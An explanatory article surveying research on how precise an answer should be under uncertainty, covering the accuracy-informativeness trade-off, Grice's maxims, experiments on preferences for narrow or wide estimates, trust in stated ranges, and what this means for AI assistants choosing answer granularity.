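# How precise an answer should be under uncertainty: research on human judgment and its lessons for AI assistants

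## What the grain of an answer is, and why accuracy and informativeness conflict

The grain of an answer is how fine or coarse it is. Someone who asks when Albert Einstein was born might hear "March 14, 1879", "March 1879", "1879", "the 1870s" or "the nineteenth century", all of which are correct. Each answer includes all the dates in the one before it, so if one is true, the broader ones after it are true too. The broader answers are therefore at least as likely to be true, whatever the speaker knows, but they tell the listener less because they rule out fewer dates.

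A speaker who is certain of a date can give the exact day, but one who half remembers it has to choose between giving a more precise answer and being right more often. *Judgement, Graininess and Categories* (Yaniv and Foster, 1990), by two decision researchers at the University of Chicago, gave an early account of this choice. Their later paper, *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, described it as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. Psychologists who study memory have applied the idea to witnesses and other people recalling the past, and computer scientists now apply it to language models.

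A broad answer is sure to be at least as safe as a narrow one only if it contains the narrow one. "The 1860s" is ten times as broad as "1879", but anyone who remembers the year as 1879 will think "the 1860s" far less likely. Broad answers that do contain the narrow one are also more often right because of how memory works. The psychologists Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) point out in *Control Over Grain Size in Memory Reporting* that people often remember the gist of something after they have forgotten the details.

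### Grain for numbers and for categories

The grain of a numerical answer is the width of the interval it covers. "1879" covers one year and "the 1870s" covers ten. Speakers often leave the width unstated, and listeners infer it from the wording. In an example from Yaniv and Foster, John promises to be at a meeting at "5:00 pm" and Bill promises "fivish". Both arrive at 5:15. John's lateness seems worse because he committed to a finer grain. "An hour" is likewise coarser than "60 minutes", since people readily say "an hour" for 55 or 64 minutes.

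Some coarse answers have no definite bounds. In an example from *Strategic Regulation of Grain Size in Memory Reporting* (Goldsmith, Koriat and Weinberg-Eliezer, 2002), a witness can give a man's height as "5 feet 11 inches", "around 6 feet" or "fairly tall". The researchers used numerical intervals in their experiments because widths are easy to measure. They provisionally assumed that vague words follow similar principles, and said that someone would eventually have to test this.

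Categories have grain too. Einstein can be correctly described as a theoretical physicist, a physicist or a scientist. A numerical range is coarser when it is wider, and a category is coarser when it contains more, as "scientist" contains all physicists and a larger number of other people. Places (San Diego, California, the United States) and names can be ordered in the same way. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, list three correct answers to the question of who wrote the play *The Adding Machine*: Elmer Rice, an American playwright, and a playwright. They class the coarsest answers as trivial, meaning those that anyone could give from the question alone, such as "Earth" for a person's place of birth.

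Categorical answers have no width to measure, but one can count the possibilities they leave open. *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (Ellinger and Groh, 2026) does this for 1,092 cities where well-known people were born or died. Naming the continent typically leaves about 307 possible cities, naming the country leaves 32, and naming the region leaves about 4.

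*Granuscore* (Ellinger, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes grain from the amount of detail in a sentence. "The skateboarder won the competition and set a new record" gives more detail than "The skateboarder won the competition", but the grain is the same because both sentences describe the person at the same level of specificity. A long answer can therefore be coarser than a short one.

### Informativeness

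Informativeness is how much an answer narrows down the possibilities, if it is true. In *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information*, the philosophers Carnap and Bar-Hillel (1952) measured it using the probability *p* that a statement is true before considering the evidence. The lower *p* is, the more the statement rules out. One of their measures is 1 − *p*. Another is log₂(1/*p*), which is in bits, and each bit halves the remaining possibilities.

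Suppose a listener knows only that someone was born within a certain thousand-year span, and considers every day in that span equally likely. The answers then score as follows. The last column uses Ellinger and Groh's scale, where an exact day counts as 100%.

| Answer | Chance of being true beforehand (*p*) | 1 − *p* | Bits | Share of the information in an exact day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Century | 1 in 10 | 0.9 | 3.3 | 18% |
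| Decade | 1 in 100 | 0.99 | 6.6 | 36% |
| Year | 1 in 1,000 | 0.999 | 10.0 | 54% |
| Month | 1 in 12,000 | 0.99992 | 13.6 | 73% |
| Day | 1 in 365,000 | 0.999997 | 18.5 | 100% |

Both measures rank the answers in the same order, but they differ in how much a coarser answer loses. Giving the year instead of the day loses about a thousandth of a point by the first measure and nearly half of the information by the second. Any claim about how much an answer loses by being broad therefore depends on the measure chosen.

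The numbers also depend on what the listener already knows. Hearing that someone was born in "the twentieth century" is informative if he is an obscure poet, but not if the listener knows he retired last week. Neither measure accounts for why the listener wants the answer. A teacher placing Einstein on a timeline needs only "1879", while someone planning a birthday event needs the day and month but not the year.

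The definition includes the words "if it is true", so a false answer can still be highly informative. *Semantic Conceptions of Information* (2005), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a caterer for an event that exactly 200 people will attend. The caterer would learn more from the false answer "201" than from the true answer "between 100 and 200". An odd consequence of separating informativeness from truth is that a self-contradiction, whose probability is zero, gets an infinite score in bits. Partly for this reason, the philosopher Luciano Floridi reserves the word "information" for what is true, while accepting that false statements can be informative. The separation is useful for studying grain because researchers couldn't weigh informativeness against accuracy if one were part of the other.

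### Hit rate and calibration

An answer is a hit if it contains the true value, and the hit rate is the share of answers that do. Someone who gives intervals for ten historical dates has a hit rate of 60% if six of the intervals contain the true date. Most of the work on grain uses "accuracy" in this sense, but Ackerman and Goldsmith caution that other writers use the word for precision, or for how close an answer comes to the truth.

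How close a wrong answer comes to the truth can matter a good deal, but hit rate doesn't measure it. The University of Chicago dates from 1892, so "the 1880s" and "1885" both miss, and the middle of each answer is seven years off. To tell such answers apart, Yaniv and Foster (1997), in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, used the normalized error, which is the distance from the truth to the middle of the interval, divided by the interval's width. This error is 0.7 for "the 1880s" and 7 for "1885". An interval contains the truth whenever this error is 0.5 or less. Listeners, however, often prefer a narrow interval that just misses the truth to a very wide one that contains it.

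Calibration is the match between stated confidence and hit rate, the share of answers that turn out to be right. A forecaster who gives twenty intervals, each with 90% confidence, is well calibrated if eighteen of them contain the true value. If only eleven do, the hit rate is 55%, and the intervals were too narrow for the stated confidence. This is called overprecision.

Well-calibrated answers can still be useless. Someone asked for a hundred 95% confidence intervals could answer "zero to one billion" for ninety-five of them and give obviously wrong intervals for the other five, and would be perfectly calibrated. Less extreme cases are common in forecasting. In an example from Yaniv and Foster, a forecaster might estimate next year's inflation as "5%", "4–6%" or "2–20%". The last estimate is the most likely to be correct but the least useful to someone choosing a mortgage.

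How sharply accuracy and informativeness conflict depends on how detailed the speaker's knowledge is. Imagine someone who thinks their best guess at Einstein's date of birth has a 20% chance of being right to the day, 90% to the year and 98% to the decade. Giving the year instead of the day raises the chance of being right by 70 percentage points and loses 46 points of information on the scale in the table. Giving the decade instead of the year raises the chance by only 8 more percentage points and loses another 18 points of information. The first step seems much more worthwhile than the second, although its value also depends on how serious an error would be for the listener.

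### Coarsening, hedging and abstention

Choosing a coarser answer is only one way to deal with doubt. Suppose the same speaker is confident of the year and thinks the most likely day is March 10, which is four days off. The speaker could say "March 10, 1879". In *Hedging in discourse*, the philosopher van Elswyk argues that people who make a plain statement like this present themselves as knowing it. That explains why "How do you know?" is a fair reply, and why "I don't know, but the monstera wilted" sounds contradictory. The plain date would therefore mislead the listener about both the birthday and the speaker's grounds for it.

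Coarsening means replacing the detailed answer with a broader one that is more likely to be true, in this case "1879". The listener gets the part the speaker can vouch for but loses the speaker's best guess at the rest, even though March was right. The listener also cannot tell whether the speaker was unsure of the day or thought the year was enough. Lewis (2023), in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, makes a similar complaint about probabilities. A forecaster who thinks an event has a 12% chance may say "10%" or "pretty unlikely" to avoid seeming overconfident, but people also say "10%" when they mean exactly 10%. Lewis would rather have the forecaster give the precise figure and say separately how firm it is.

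Hedging means keeping the same answer and adding words or numbers that express doubt, as in "probably March 10, 1879". Ellinger and Groh, who use this example, point out that the hedge leaves open whether the doubt is about the day, the month or the year. A cautious listener might discard the year along with the day.

Abstention means declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". The speaker asserts nothing false, and the listener knows to ask elsewhere. But the listener doesn't learn the year, and can't tell this speaker from one who has never heard of Einstein. Goldsmith and colleagues therefore treat deciding whether to answer as separate from deciding how precisely to answer. Abstaining makes more sense when no safe answer would be useful. Ackerman and Goldsmith imagine someone who has no idea when Disney released *Snow White and the Seven Dwarfs*, and who could be reasonably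 sure only of "sometime between 1880 and 1970". Most people would rather say they don't know than give that answer.

A speaker can combine a coarse answer with a more precise, hedged one. "In 1879, probably in March" takes a few more words, but it shows that the speaker is confident about the year and guessing the month.

### Grice's maxims of quantity and quality

If speakers owed listeners only the truth, the safest policy would be to always give the broadest answer. The idea that they also owe listeners enough information comes from the British philosopher Paul Grice, who presented it in lectures at Harvard in 1967. Grice (1975) argued in *Logic and Conversation* that conversation is normally cooperative, and that people expect each other to contribute what its purpose requires at that point. He set out maxims for doing this under four headings: quantity, quality, relation (be relevant)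 and manner (be clear).

Grice's maxims of quantity are "Make your contribution as informative as is required" and "Do not make your contribution more informative than is required". For example, someone mending a car who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, rather than two or six. Grice had doubts about the second maxim, because excess information may only waste time, and a rule about relevance might cover the same cases anyway. Under the maxims of quality, speakers should try to say what is true, and should not say anything they believe to be false or lack adequate evidence for.

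How precise an answer needs to be depends on the question. Ackerman and Goldsmith note that a range 100 wide would be absurdly precise for the population of New York but useless for the number of players on a hockey team.

Grice saw that the two sets of maxims can clash, and one of his examples is a case of coarsening. A is planning a holiday in France and would like to visit a friend, C, if it is not too far out of the way. A asks where C lives, and B replies, "Somewhere in the South of France." Both know that this is too vague to plan a route by. A has no reason to think B is being unhelpful, so A concludes that B does not know which town C lives in and could not name one without going beyond the evidence. B has conveyed this without saying it. Grice called this a conversational implicature, something a listener works out from how the speaker put it.

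A listener can thus learn from a coarse answer both about the world and about the limits of the speaker's knowledge. But they can infer those limits only if they clearly needed a more precise answer. If A had asked only out of curiosity, B might have thought "the South of France" was all that was worth saying.

Ackerman and Goldsmith apply Grice's maxims to grain, matching the aim of being correct to quality and the aim of being informative to quantity. The match is a little loose. Grice's maxims of quality concern what speakers believe and what evidence they have, whereas a hit rate concerns what is true, so an honest speaker with good evidence can still be wrong. Grice also didn't specify how to trade one aim against the other. He considered speaking at too great length a milder fault than saying what one believes to be false, but that leaves open how much evidence is "adequate" for naming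 a town or a day. Later theorists have proposed deriving the maxims from a single, more general principle of relevance, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005).

### Why the question arises for AI assistants

AI assistants also have to choose the grain of their answers. People tend to fit the grain to what they know. As Yona and colleagues remark, a parent gives a child's full date of birth, but perhaps only the year or decade for a celebrity. Assistants often give an exact date or city when they can reliably give only the year or country. When Yona and colleagues asked ChatGPT several times for Mark Bils's date of birth, it gave three different days, all in 1958, which was the right year. A user who saw only one of those replies, and interpreted it the way Grice says listeners interpret speakers, would assume there was good evidence for the exact day.

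## Experiments in which people compare estimates after learning the truth

Researchers can measure how much people value precision by showing them two estimates, telling them the true answer, and asking which estimate was better. Yaniv and Foster found that most people choose an estimate that misses the truth over one that contains it if the one that contains it is wide enough. Someone who cared only about whether an estimate contained the truth would never make that choice.

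### The senator and the two aides

In a 1990 experiment, Yaniv and Foster asked people to imagine being a senator preparing an argument. The senator asks two aides for quick estimates of missing figures and later compares the estimates with the truth. One question was how much the US federal government spent on education in 1987. Aide A said $20 to 40 billion and Aide B said $18 to 20 billion. The true figure was $22.5 billion, which only Aide A's range contained. For each pair of estimates, participants said which aide they would rather consult in future.

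Yaniv and Foster had devised a formula that scores an estimate by its error and its width, and they found that the formula predicted which aides people preferred. They gave no percentages in this short paper, so it is hard to tell how strong the preferences were.

### The United Nations question

Yaniv and Foster gave more detail in 1995, when they published three studies in which participants ranked estimates in order of preference. The best-known result comes from the third study. One question was how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987, and participants chose between the estimates "140–150" and "50–300" after learning that the correct number was 159. Yaniv and Foster later reported that 90% preferred "140–150", although only "50–300" contains 159.

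Participants also compared two estimates of the air distance between Chicago and New York, which is 713 miles. *The boundary effect* (Teigen, Løhre and Hohle, 2018) reports that 90% of them preferred "730–780" to "700–1500", though again only the wider range was correct. Yaniv and Foster concluded that people will accept some error in return for a more informative answer.

### The additive model

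Yaniv and Foster explained these preferences with a model that adds a cost for inaccuracy to a cost for vagueness. Isengildina and Mattos (2015), in *Accuracy-Informativeness Tradeoff for Interval Forecast Comparison*, give its exact form:

L = |t − m| / g + α ln(g)

Here *t* is the true value, *m* is the middle of the interval (or the speaker's best guess, if the speaker gives one), and *g* is the interval's width. A lower score *L* is better. The first term is the normalized error. The second term grows as the interval widens, and the weight α sets how much vagueness counts against an answer. Yaniv and Foster estimated α at 0.74.

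Widening an interval reduces the first term and increases the second. Because the second term is logarithmic, each doubling of the width adds the same amount, whether from 10 to 20 or from 100 to 200. With α at 0.74, a doubling adds 0.51, about as much as missing by another half of the interval's width. The logarithm also means that the choice of units doesn't matter, since converting miles to kilometers changes both answers' scores by the same amount.

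For the United Nations question, the middle of "140–150" is 145, which is 14 away from the truth. Dividing by the width of 10 gives a normalized error of 1.4. The middle of "50–300" is 175, which is 16 away, and dividing by 250 gives 0.064. The full scores are therefore:

- "140–150": 1.4 + 2.30α
- "50–300": 0.064 + 5.52α

The narrow answer has the better score whenever α is above about 0.42. At α = 0.74, the narrow answer scores 3.10 and the wide one 4.15 (lower is better), so the model correctly predicts that most people chose the narrow answer.

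The model sometimes scores a wider answer better than a narrow one. If the alternative to "140–150" had been "130–160", which has the same midpoint but contains the truth, it would have scored 2.98, slightly better than the narrow answer's 3.10. "120–170" would have scored 3.17, slightly worse. The model therefore predicts that people will prefer a correct answer three times as wide as an incorrect one, but will stop preferring it at about five times the width. "50–300" was 25 times as wide, so the famous result shows that people reject an extremely vague answer but provides little evidence about moderately vague ones.

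The formula also gives no bonus for containing the truth, so an interval that just reaches the true value scores almost the same as one that just falls short. Isengildina and Mattos note that Yaniv and Foster's model outperformed the alternatives they tried, but that they chose its form subjectively rather than deriving it from data.

### Narrowness or closeness

A person might prefer "140–150" because it is narrow or because it is close to 159. The United Nations pair doesn't fully separate these reasons, because the middle of the narrow answer was also slightly closer to the truth. The table compares it with three other pairs from Yaniv and Foster's work. In the last pair, an example they used to explain the trade-off, two people guess the age of someone who is 39. The final column gives the weight α above which the narrow answer scores better in the model.

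| Question | Truth | Narrow answer (misses) | Wide answer (contains truth) | Distance from truth to middle: narrow, wide | Break-even α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN members | 159 | 140–150 | 50–300 | 14, 16 | 0.42 |
| Chicago to New York, miles | 713 | 730–780 | 700–1500 | 42, 387 | 0.13 |
| Education spending, $ billion | 22.5 | 18–20 | 20–40 | 3.5, 7.5 | 0.60 |
| A person's age | 39 | 40–42 | 25–40 | 2, 6.5 | 0.28 |

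In every pair, the narrower answer also has the midpoint closer to the truth, so someone who ignored width and judged by midpoint alone would make the same choices as someone who follows the model.

Closeness to the truth is still an unlikely explanation for the United Nations result. The middle of the narrow answer is only two countries closer, and to notice this, people would have had to work out that the middle of "50–300" is 175. In the Chicago pair, closeness could have had a much larger effect, since one middle was nine times as far off as the other, yet the share who preferred the narrow answer was also 90%. That comparison is only suggestive, because the questions differed in other ways and a share of 90% could not have risen much.

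A better test would make people choose between closeness and narrowness. With the truth still at 159, they could be offered "140–150" and "35–285", whose middle is 160. People who cared more about closeness would then choose the wide answer, and people who cared more about narrowness would choose the narrow one. A milder test would give both answers the same middle, as with "140–150" and "20–270", so that neither middle was closer to the truth. Neither of the 1995 pairs in the table does this.

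### Asking which answer was more correct

Teigen and colleagues, a group of Norwegian psychologists, did compare intervals with the same middle, though they asked a different question. They told 250 American adults that two geologists had predicted how far lava would flow from a volcano, with Geologist A saying 25 to 35 km and Geologist B saying 5 to 55 km. Participants then learned that the lava had flowed 45, 55 or 65 km, depending on their group, and rated how correct each geologist had been on a scale from 1 to 7. They rated B as clearly more correct. B's ratings were about as high when the lava flowed 55 km, the edge of B's range, as when it flowed 45 km, and fell only when it flowed 65 km.

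In a second experiment, Geologist A gave a 50% chance that a flood would extend 4 to 7 km, and Geologist B gave a 90% chance that it would extend 2 to 9 km. The two forecasts are compatible, because being 90% sure requires a wider range than being 50% sure. The flood reached 2, 3, 8 or 9 km, always outside A's range but within B's. B's average rating was 6.06 and A's was 3.17. A had claimed only an even chance of being right, so a single miss was hardly evidence of a bad forecast.

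Yaniv and Foster's formula doesn't fit these ratings well. With α at 0.74, it gives A a slightly better score than B (1.65 against 1.80) when the flood reached 8 km.

In the third experiment, the narrower forecast also had a most likely value closer to the outcome. Some of the 170 Norwegian students read that lava would most likely flow 35 km, with a minimum of 20 and a maximum of 40. Others read that it would most likely flow 25 km, with a minimum of 10 and a maximum of 50. The lava flowed 45 km. Students rated the second forecast, whose range included 45 km, as more correct.

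Teigen and colleagues suggest two reasons why their results differ from the earlier ones. Yaniv and Foster had asked which answer people preferred, rather than which was more accurate, and the wide answers in their examples were also misleading. An answer of "700–1500", for instance, might lead someone to expect a flight of 1,100 miles.

The wording of the question probably doesn't fully explain the result. In a fourth experiment, one expert predicted that a lake would most likely rise by 40 cm, and another that it would most likely rise by 20 to 60 cm. Besides rating accuracy, 180 students rated each expert's expertise and how much they would trust that expert's future forecasts, which is close to what the senator had to decide. Their trust in the second expert was about the same whether the lake rose by 40, 50 or 60 cm, but dropped when it rose by 70. So whether the range included the true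 value affected trust too, at least when the range was of a reasonable size.

People judge a limit less strictly when the speaker words it loosely. In a fifth experiment, students saw the same range of 20 to 60 cm and filled in the amount in an expert's statement about how much the lake "can" rise. Most wrote 60 cm. When the lake then rose by 70 cm, those who had written 60 still considered the statement fairly accurate.

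### Putting a price on a hit

The choice between "140–150" and "50–300" had no consequences, and a listener who had to act on one of them might judge them differently. Someone seating one delegate from each country, for example, would be nine seats short after relying on 150, but would have little idea how many seats to set out given "50–300". The participants also knew that the narrow answer had missed by only nine, while someone hearing it before learning the truth couldn't have known how far off it was.

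Isengildina and Mattos asked 39 economics students to imagine that they had bought shares at $45 each and could buy forecasts of the share price in six months. One forecast gave a range $4 wide and cost $30, and others gave different ranges at different prices. For each possible share price in six months, the students said which forecast they would wish they had bought. The researchers then estimated how much each forecast was worth to the students from the share price at which their choice changed.

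Students valued forecasts at an average of $33.32 when they contained the final price and $26.86 when they did not. Differences in error and width explained part of this gap, but after accounting for both, containing the final price still added about $4. Each extra unit of normalized error reduced a forecast's value by 67 cents, and each doubling of its width reduced it by about 80 cents.

This suggests that Yaniv and Foster's formula lacks something important. Applying these amounts to the United Nations pair puts "50–300" about a dollar ahead, because the bonus for containing the truth outweighs the cost of vagueness, yet 90% of people chose the other estimate. The calculation extrapolates far beyond the results, since the forecasts were at most $6 wide, but it shows how much the result depends on whether a hit earns a bonus.

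The students also disliked width more than the original model would suggest. When Isengildina and Mattos fitted Yaniv and Foster's formula to their data, they got a weight on width of 1.46, about twice the original 0.74. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because this fit assumed that a unit of normalized error costs a dollar. The fitted formula explained 21% of the variation in what students would pay. Adding a bonus for hits and letting the cost of error vary raised this to 33%. Replacing the logarithm of the width with the width itself, and treating overestimates and underestimates separately, raised it to 44%. It is therefore unclear whether the penalty for width is logarithmic.

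Dietvorst's *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions* also found that when people predict a single number, they care more about being right than about how wrong they can expect to be. *People Care More About Being Right Than Avoiding Mistakes, New Study Finds*, a summary from INFORMS, a professional society for operations research, reports that participants saw how likely various outcomes were and then made a prediction. They tended to pick the value most likely to be exactly right, even when another would have been closer on average. Their satisfaction fell sharply when they were slightly wrong instead of exactly right, but much less as the error grew further. These experiments support the idea that people place extra value on being right, but they didn't vary the width of an answer, so they don't show how much vagueness people would accept to be right.

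### How precision makes an error seem larger

The formula heavily penalizes a narrow answer that misses by a wide margin. In an example from Yaniv and Foster's 1997 paper, one person says the United Nations has "120–140" members and another says "130–132". The midpoints of these ranges are 29 and 28 away from the true number, 159, but the first answer gets a much better score, 3.7 against 14.5, where lower is better.

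Stated precision can reverse which of two answers seems better. In *Number Preference, Precision and Implicit Confidence*, Welsh, Navarro and Begg (2011) imagine asking two people for the height of Mount Everest, which they give as 8,844.43 meters. One says "9km" and the other "8925 metres". The second answer is closer, with an error of about 81 meters rather than 156. But "9km" implies a height between 8.5 and 9.5 km, which is correct, whereas "8925 metres" implies accuracy to the nearest meter. When each error is divided by the width of the range the answer implies, the result is about 0.16 for "9km" and 81 for "8925 metres".

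The Everest pair would make a useful experiment because the precise answer is closer to the truth but the coarse one does better by the formula. Welsh and colleagues used the pair as an illustration and didn't test which answer listeners would choose.

### Why someone might reasonably prefer a wrong answer

A person choosing whom to consult next time has reason to consider more than whether an answer was right, because the person who got it wrong may know more. The strength of this reason depends on how confident the listener thinks the speaker was.

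Suppose that each speaker's beliefs follow a bell curve centered on the middle of the interval, and that the interval covers 45% of the curve, which is realistic because people's intervals often contain the truth only about half the time. The person who said "140–150" then gave 159 about six times as much probability as the person who said "50–300". But if both speakers meant their intervals to be 95% certain, the wide interval gave 159 more than 100,000 times as much probability as the narrow one. Preferring the narrow answer therefore makes sense if the intervals cover 45% of the curve, but not if they cover 95%.

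The same reasoning can't explain the ratings in the flood experiment. A 50% chance of 4 to 7 km and a 90% chance of 2 to 9 km imply almost the same bell curve, so neither geologist showed better knowledge. Participants still rated the geologist who gave the wider range as far more correct.

A bold guess can also impress people when it nearly comes true. Teigen and colleagues describe an experiment in which one student predicted that the next person to enter a room would be over 6 feet 8 inches tall, and another predicted someone under that height. The person was 6 feet 7. Many participants preferred the first student, who was wrong but had predicted someone unusually tall. The speaker's expertise may also matter. Nakamura (2010), in *Wrong prediction by experts provide more support than that by novices*, concluded that people give more credit to a wrong prediction when an expert makes it.

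Welsh and colleagues found that precision is a weak sign of knowledge. They showed 40 people a list of facts with four-digit answers, none ending in zero, and then tested them on 20 of them. Most people gave some round numbers. More precise answers tended to be more accurate, but the average correlation between precision and accuracy was only 0.22. Part of that correlation remained after the researchers accounted for people's stated confidence, so precision carried some information that stated confidence did not.

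Seven of the 40 people gave every answer to the last digit. Their answers were off by 23.3% on average, compared with 12.6% for everyone else, and they were slightly less confident, so a listener who took their precision as a sign of knowledge would have been misled. Welsh and colleagues think these people filled in final digits more or less at random when they were unsure.

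## Experiments in which people judge precise and vague forecasts before the outcome is known

Listeners can see how precise an estimate is, but they usually have to judge it before they can check whether it is correct. They tend to think a speaker who gives a narrow range knows more. They are much less bothered by a range when the speaker gives a best guess first.

### Two meanings of "certain"

In *Climate scientists' wide prediction intervals*, Løhre, Juanchich and colleagues (2019) showed people forecasts from two fictional teams of climate scientists. One team predicted that temperatures would rise by 1.1 to 6.4°C by 2099, and the other predicted a rise of 2.2 to 5.4°C. A second pair of forecasts was for sea level rise, with ranges of 18 to 59 cm and 23 to 51 cm. In each pair, the wider range contains the narrower one, so it is at least as likely to be correct.

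Løhre and colleagues ran five experiments of this kind, with 923 British students and American online workers, and varied the question. In some versions, they asked which forecast "conveys more certainty" or "conveys more uncertainty", and most people considered the narrow range more certain. In others, they asked which forecast was more likely, or "more certain", to be correct. Only about 40% then chose the wide range and 25% chose the narrow one, while most of the others said the two were equal.

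In the fourth experiment, where participants could not answer "equal", changing a few words in the question reversed the majority's choice. Most of those asked which range was more certain to be correct chose the wide one, while most of those asked which range conveyed more certainty still chose the narrow one.

These two majorities are consistent, because "certain" can describe either how sure a speaker seems or how likely a statement is to be true. A forecast that tomorrow's temperature in Oslo will be between −35 and +35°C is almost sure to be true, but it suggests that the forecaster has no idea what the weather will be. The 25% who thought the narrow range more likely to be correct were wrong, whatever they thought of the two teams.

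In a sixth experiment, the researchers explained both ways of thinking to 105 students in Oslo, who rated how intuitive, natural, appealing, logical and complicated each one was. The students preferred the idea that wide ranges convey uncertainty, but only by an average of 0.42 points on a seven-point scale. People may also hold both views at once. Løhre and colleagues describe a 1990 study by Teigen in which people had more confidence in precise statements than in vague ones, but also picked the precise statement as the one they would be more skeptical of.

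Forecasters can remove much of the ambiguity by stating a probability. When Teigen and colleagues gave a wide range a 90% probability and a narrow range a 50% probability, most people said the wide range was more certain.

### Precision as a sign of competence

People in the fourth climate experiment also rated each team's expertise. The team with the narrow temperature range averaged 3.79 and the team with the wide range 2.82, according to Løhre and colleagues' supplement. Participants also found the narrow forecasts slightly easier to understand. They knew nothing about the teams except the width of their ranges, so the difference in expertise ratings would probably be smaller if they also knew the forecasters' qualifications or records.

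Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer (2014) likewise argued, in *Show Me the Numbers*, that people treat precision as a sign of a speaker's confidence. An experiment by Zhang and Schwarz (2013), in *The power of precise numbers*, suggests that this depends on who is speaking. They told 112 Americans the retail price of a DVD drive and asked them to estimate what the retailer had paid for it. When the price came from a retailer, estimates stayed closer to the precise price. On average, people guessed that the cost was $4.70 lower when they saw "$29.75" and $8.20 lower when they saw "$30".

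Other participants believed that a computer program had calculated the average price at three stores. Precision made no significant difference to their guesses, which were $7.60 below the round price and $8.10 below the precise one. Zhang and Schwarz explain this using Grice's maxims. A person who says "$29.75" has chosen to be that precise and presumably has a reason, whereas a program has no such intention. A simpler explanation is that an average of three prices will rarely be a round number, so a listener learns nothing from the extra digits.

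Precision also has to be relevant to what the listener wants to know. In another experiment, people read that the basketball player LeBron James ranked fifth in the league for shooting and made either "50%" or "50.2%" of his shots. Their average estimate for the player ranked eighth was 41.0% after the round number and 47.3% after the precise one. Precision had no significant effect on estimates for the player ranked 108th. A tenth of a percentage point could separate close rivals, but it is little help in estimating the figure for someone a hundred places lower.

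These experiments measured how much a number influenced people's estimates, but did not directly measure how competent people thought the speaker was. In earlier work, Zhang and Schwarz found that people also considered a quantity more reliable when a speaker gave it in finer units, such as "120 minutes" instead of "2 hours". This effect disappeared when the speaker seemed untrustworthy, self-interested or ignorant of the subject.

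### Whether listeners take round numbers as approximate

Katzir and Ariel (2026), in *Don't overthink! Round number expressions are interpreted sharp*, found that listeners know that speakers round numbers but seldom apply this knowledge when interpreting them. Some linguists, notably Manfred Krifka, argue instead that this knowledge leads listeners to take round numbers as approximate. If listeners seldom apply it, rounding a forecast might not show doubt, even if precise numbers suggest knowledge.

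In one experiment, 420 Americans read statements such as "There are 30 marbles in the red bowl" and then learned the true number, which might be 33. They judged whether the speaker had given a reasonable description. They accepted small errors more often when the speaker had used a round number like 30 rather than one like 32.

In the next experiment, 236 people read only the statement and judged whether, according to the speaker, there were "27–33 marbles" in the bowl. They accepted this range only 10% of the time when the speaker had given a plain number, and hardly more often for round numbers than for others. They accepted it 86% of the time when the speaker had said "about".

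People might have rejected "27–33" because they had a different range in mind. Katzir and Ariel therefore repeated the experiment, replacing the range with "close to 30". Acceptance after a plain number rose to 37%, still far below the 87% after "about". In a final experiment, people learned the true number and judged whether the speaker was right. When the statement was off by three, they said the speaker was right only 15% of the time.

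These results come from counts of objects, and people may be more lenient about measurements. Katzir and Ariel cite a 2022 study by Beltrama and Schwarz in which between 35% and 45% of participants accepted "200" as right when the true measurement was 207.06. Many forecasts are of measured quantities, such as temperatures and distances, so listeners may allow them more leeway. But most participants in that study still did not accept the round number, so a speaker who says "30" to show doubt can't rely on the listener to notice.

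### Adding a range to a best guess

A speaker can express doubt more openly by giving a range around a best guess. van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested whether this reduces trust. They gave 1,122 people a short text about unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. The unemployment text gave an estimate of 1,484,000 people out of work in the UK. Some participants also saw a range of 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. Others read instead that there was "some uncertainty" and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". These were facts about the present or past rather than forecasts, but readers were equally unable to check them.

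Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues made the same comparison early in the COVID-19 pandemic (*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, 2023). In their first study, 10,519 people in 12 countries read that about 17% of people aged 70 to 80 who caught the disease needed hospital care. Some also saw the range, 10% to 34%. In a second study, 2,309 people in the UK read either an estimate of current daily deaths or a forecast for the coming week. The forecast was 591 deaths a day, with a range of 371 to 1,081.

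The table shows how much people trusted the number, on a scale from 1 to 7. The figures for the 12 countries come from a statistical model that allows for differences between countries.

| Study | Number alone | Number with a range | Number with a verbal warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| van der Bles and colleagues, first experiment | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Kerr and colleagues, 12 countries | 4.28 | 4.13 | 4.02 |
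| Kerr and colleagues, UK | 4.12 | 4.23 | 3.76 |

Adding a range had little effect on trust in the number. Neither the drop in the first row nor the rise in the third was statistically significant. Only the very large international study detected a loss of trust, of 0.15 points. The verbal warning reduced trust more than the range did in every study. Trust in the people who produced the number changed less than trust in the number itself, and a range had no significant effect on trust in those people in any of the three studies. In the UK study, results were similar for forecasts and current estimates.

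van der Bles and colleagues also tested a range on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers of an article about unemployment answered a short survey. Readers who saw the rate as "3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" thought it slightly less certain than readers who saw only "3.9%", but trusted it no less. This was a very narrow range, so it was a mild test.

The evidence is mixed. Kerr and colleagues cite another COVID-19 study in which people expressed less trust in scientists after seeing a range for future deaths instead of a single number. Kerr and colleagues also never found that admitting uncertainty increased trust, although it did in some studies of earthquake and climate forecasts.

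In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018), 4,806 people across 11 studies received advice about an uncertain event, then rated the advice or chose between two advisers. They gave lower ratings to advisers who said they were "not sure", but did not dislike advisers who gave ranges or numerical probabilities, or who said that one outcome was "more likely" than another. According to *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, a summary from the University of Chicago's business school, most people who chose between advisers preferred the one whose advice included uncertainty. The exception was the word "probably", which people disliked when an otherwise confident adviser used it.

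The same researchers then measured whether people would follow such advice when money was at stake. In *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) ran 12 studies with 17,615 people, most of whom predicted the results of sports games. After making their own prediction, participants saw an adviser's best guess, such as 45 total points in a football game. Some also saw a range, such as a 75% chance of between 30 and 60 points. In most of the studies, participants then chose whether to submit their own number or the adviser's, and earned a bonus if the submitted number was close enough to the result.

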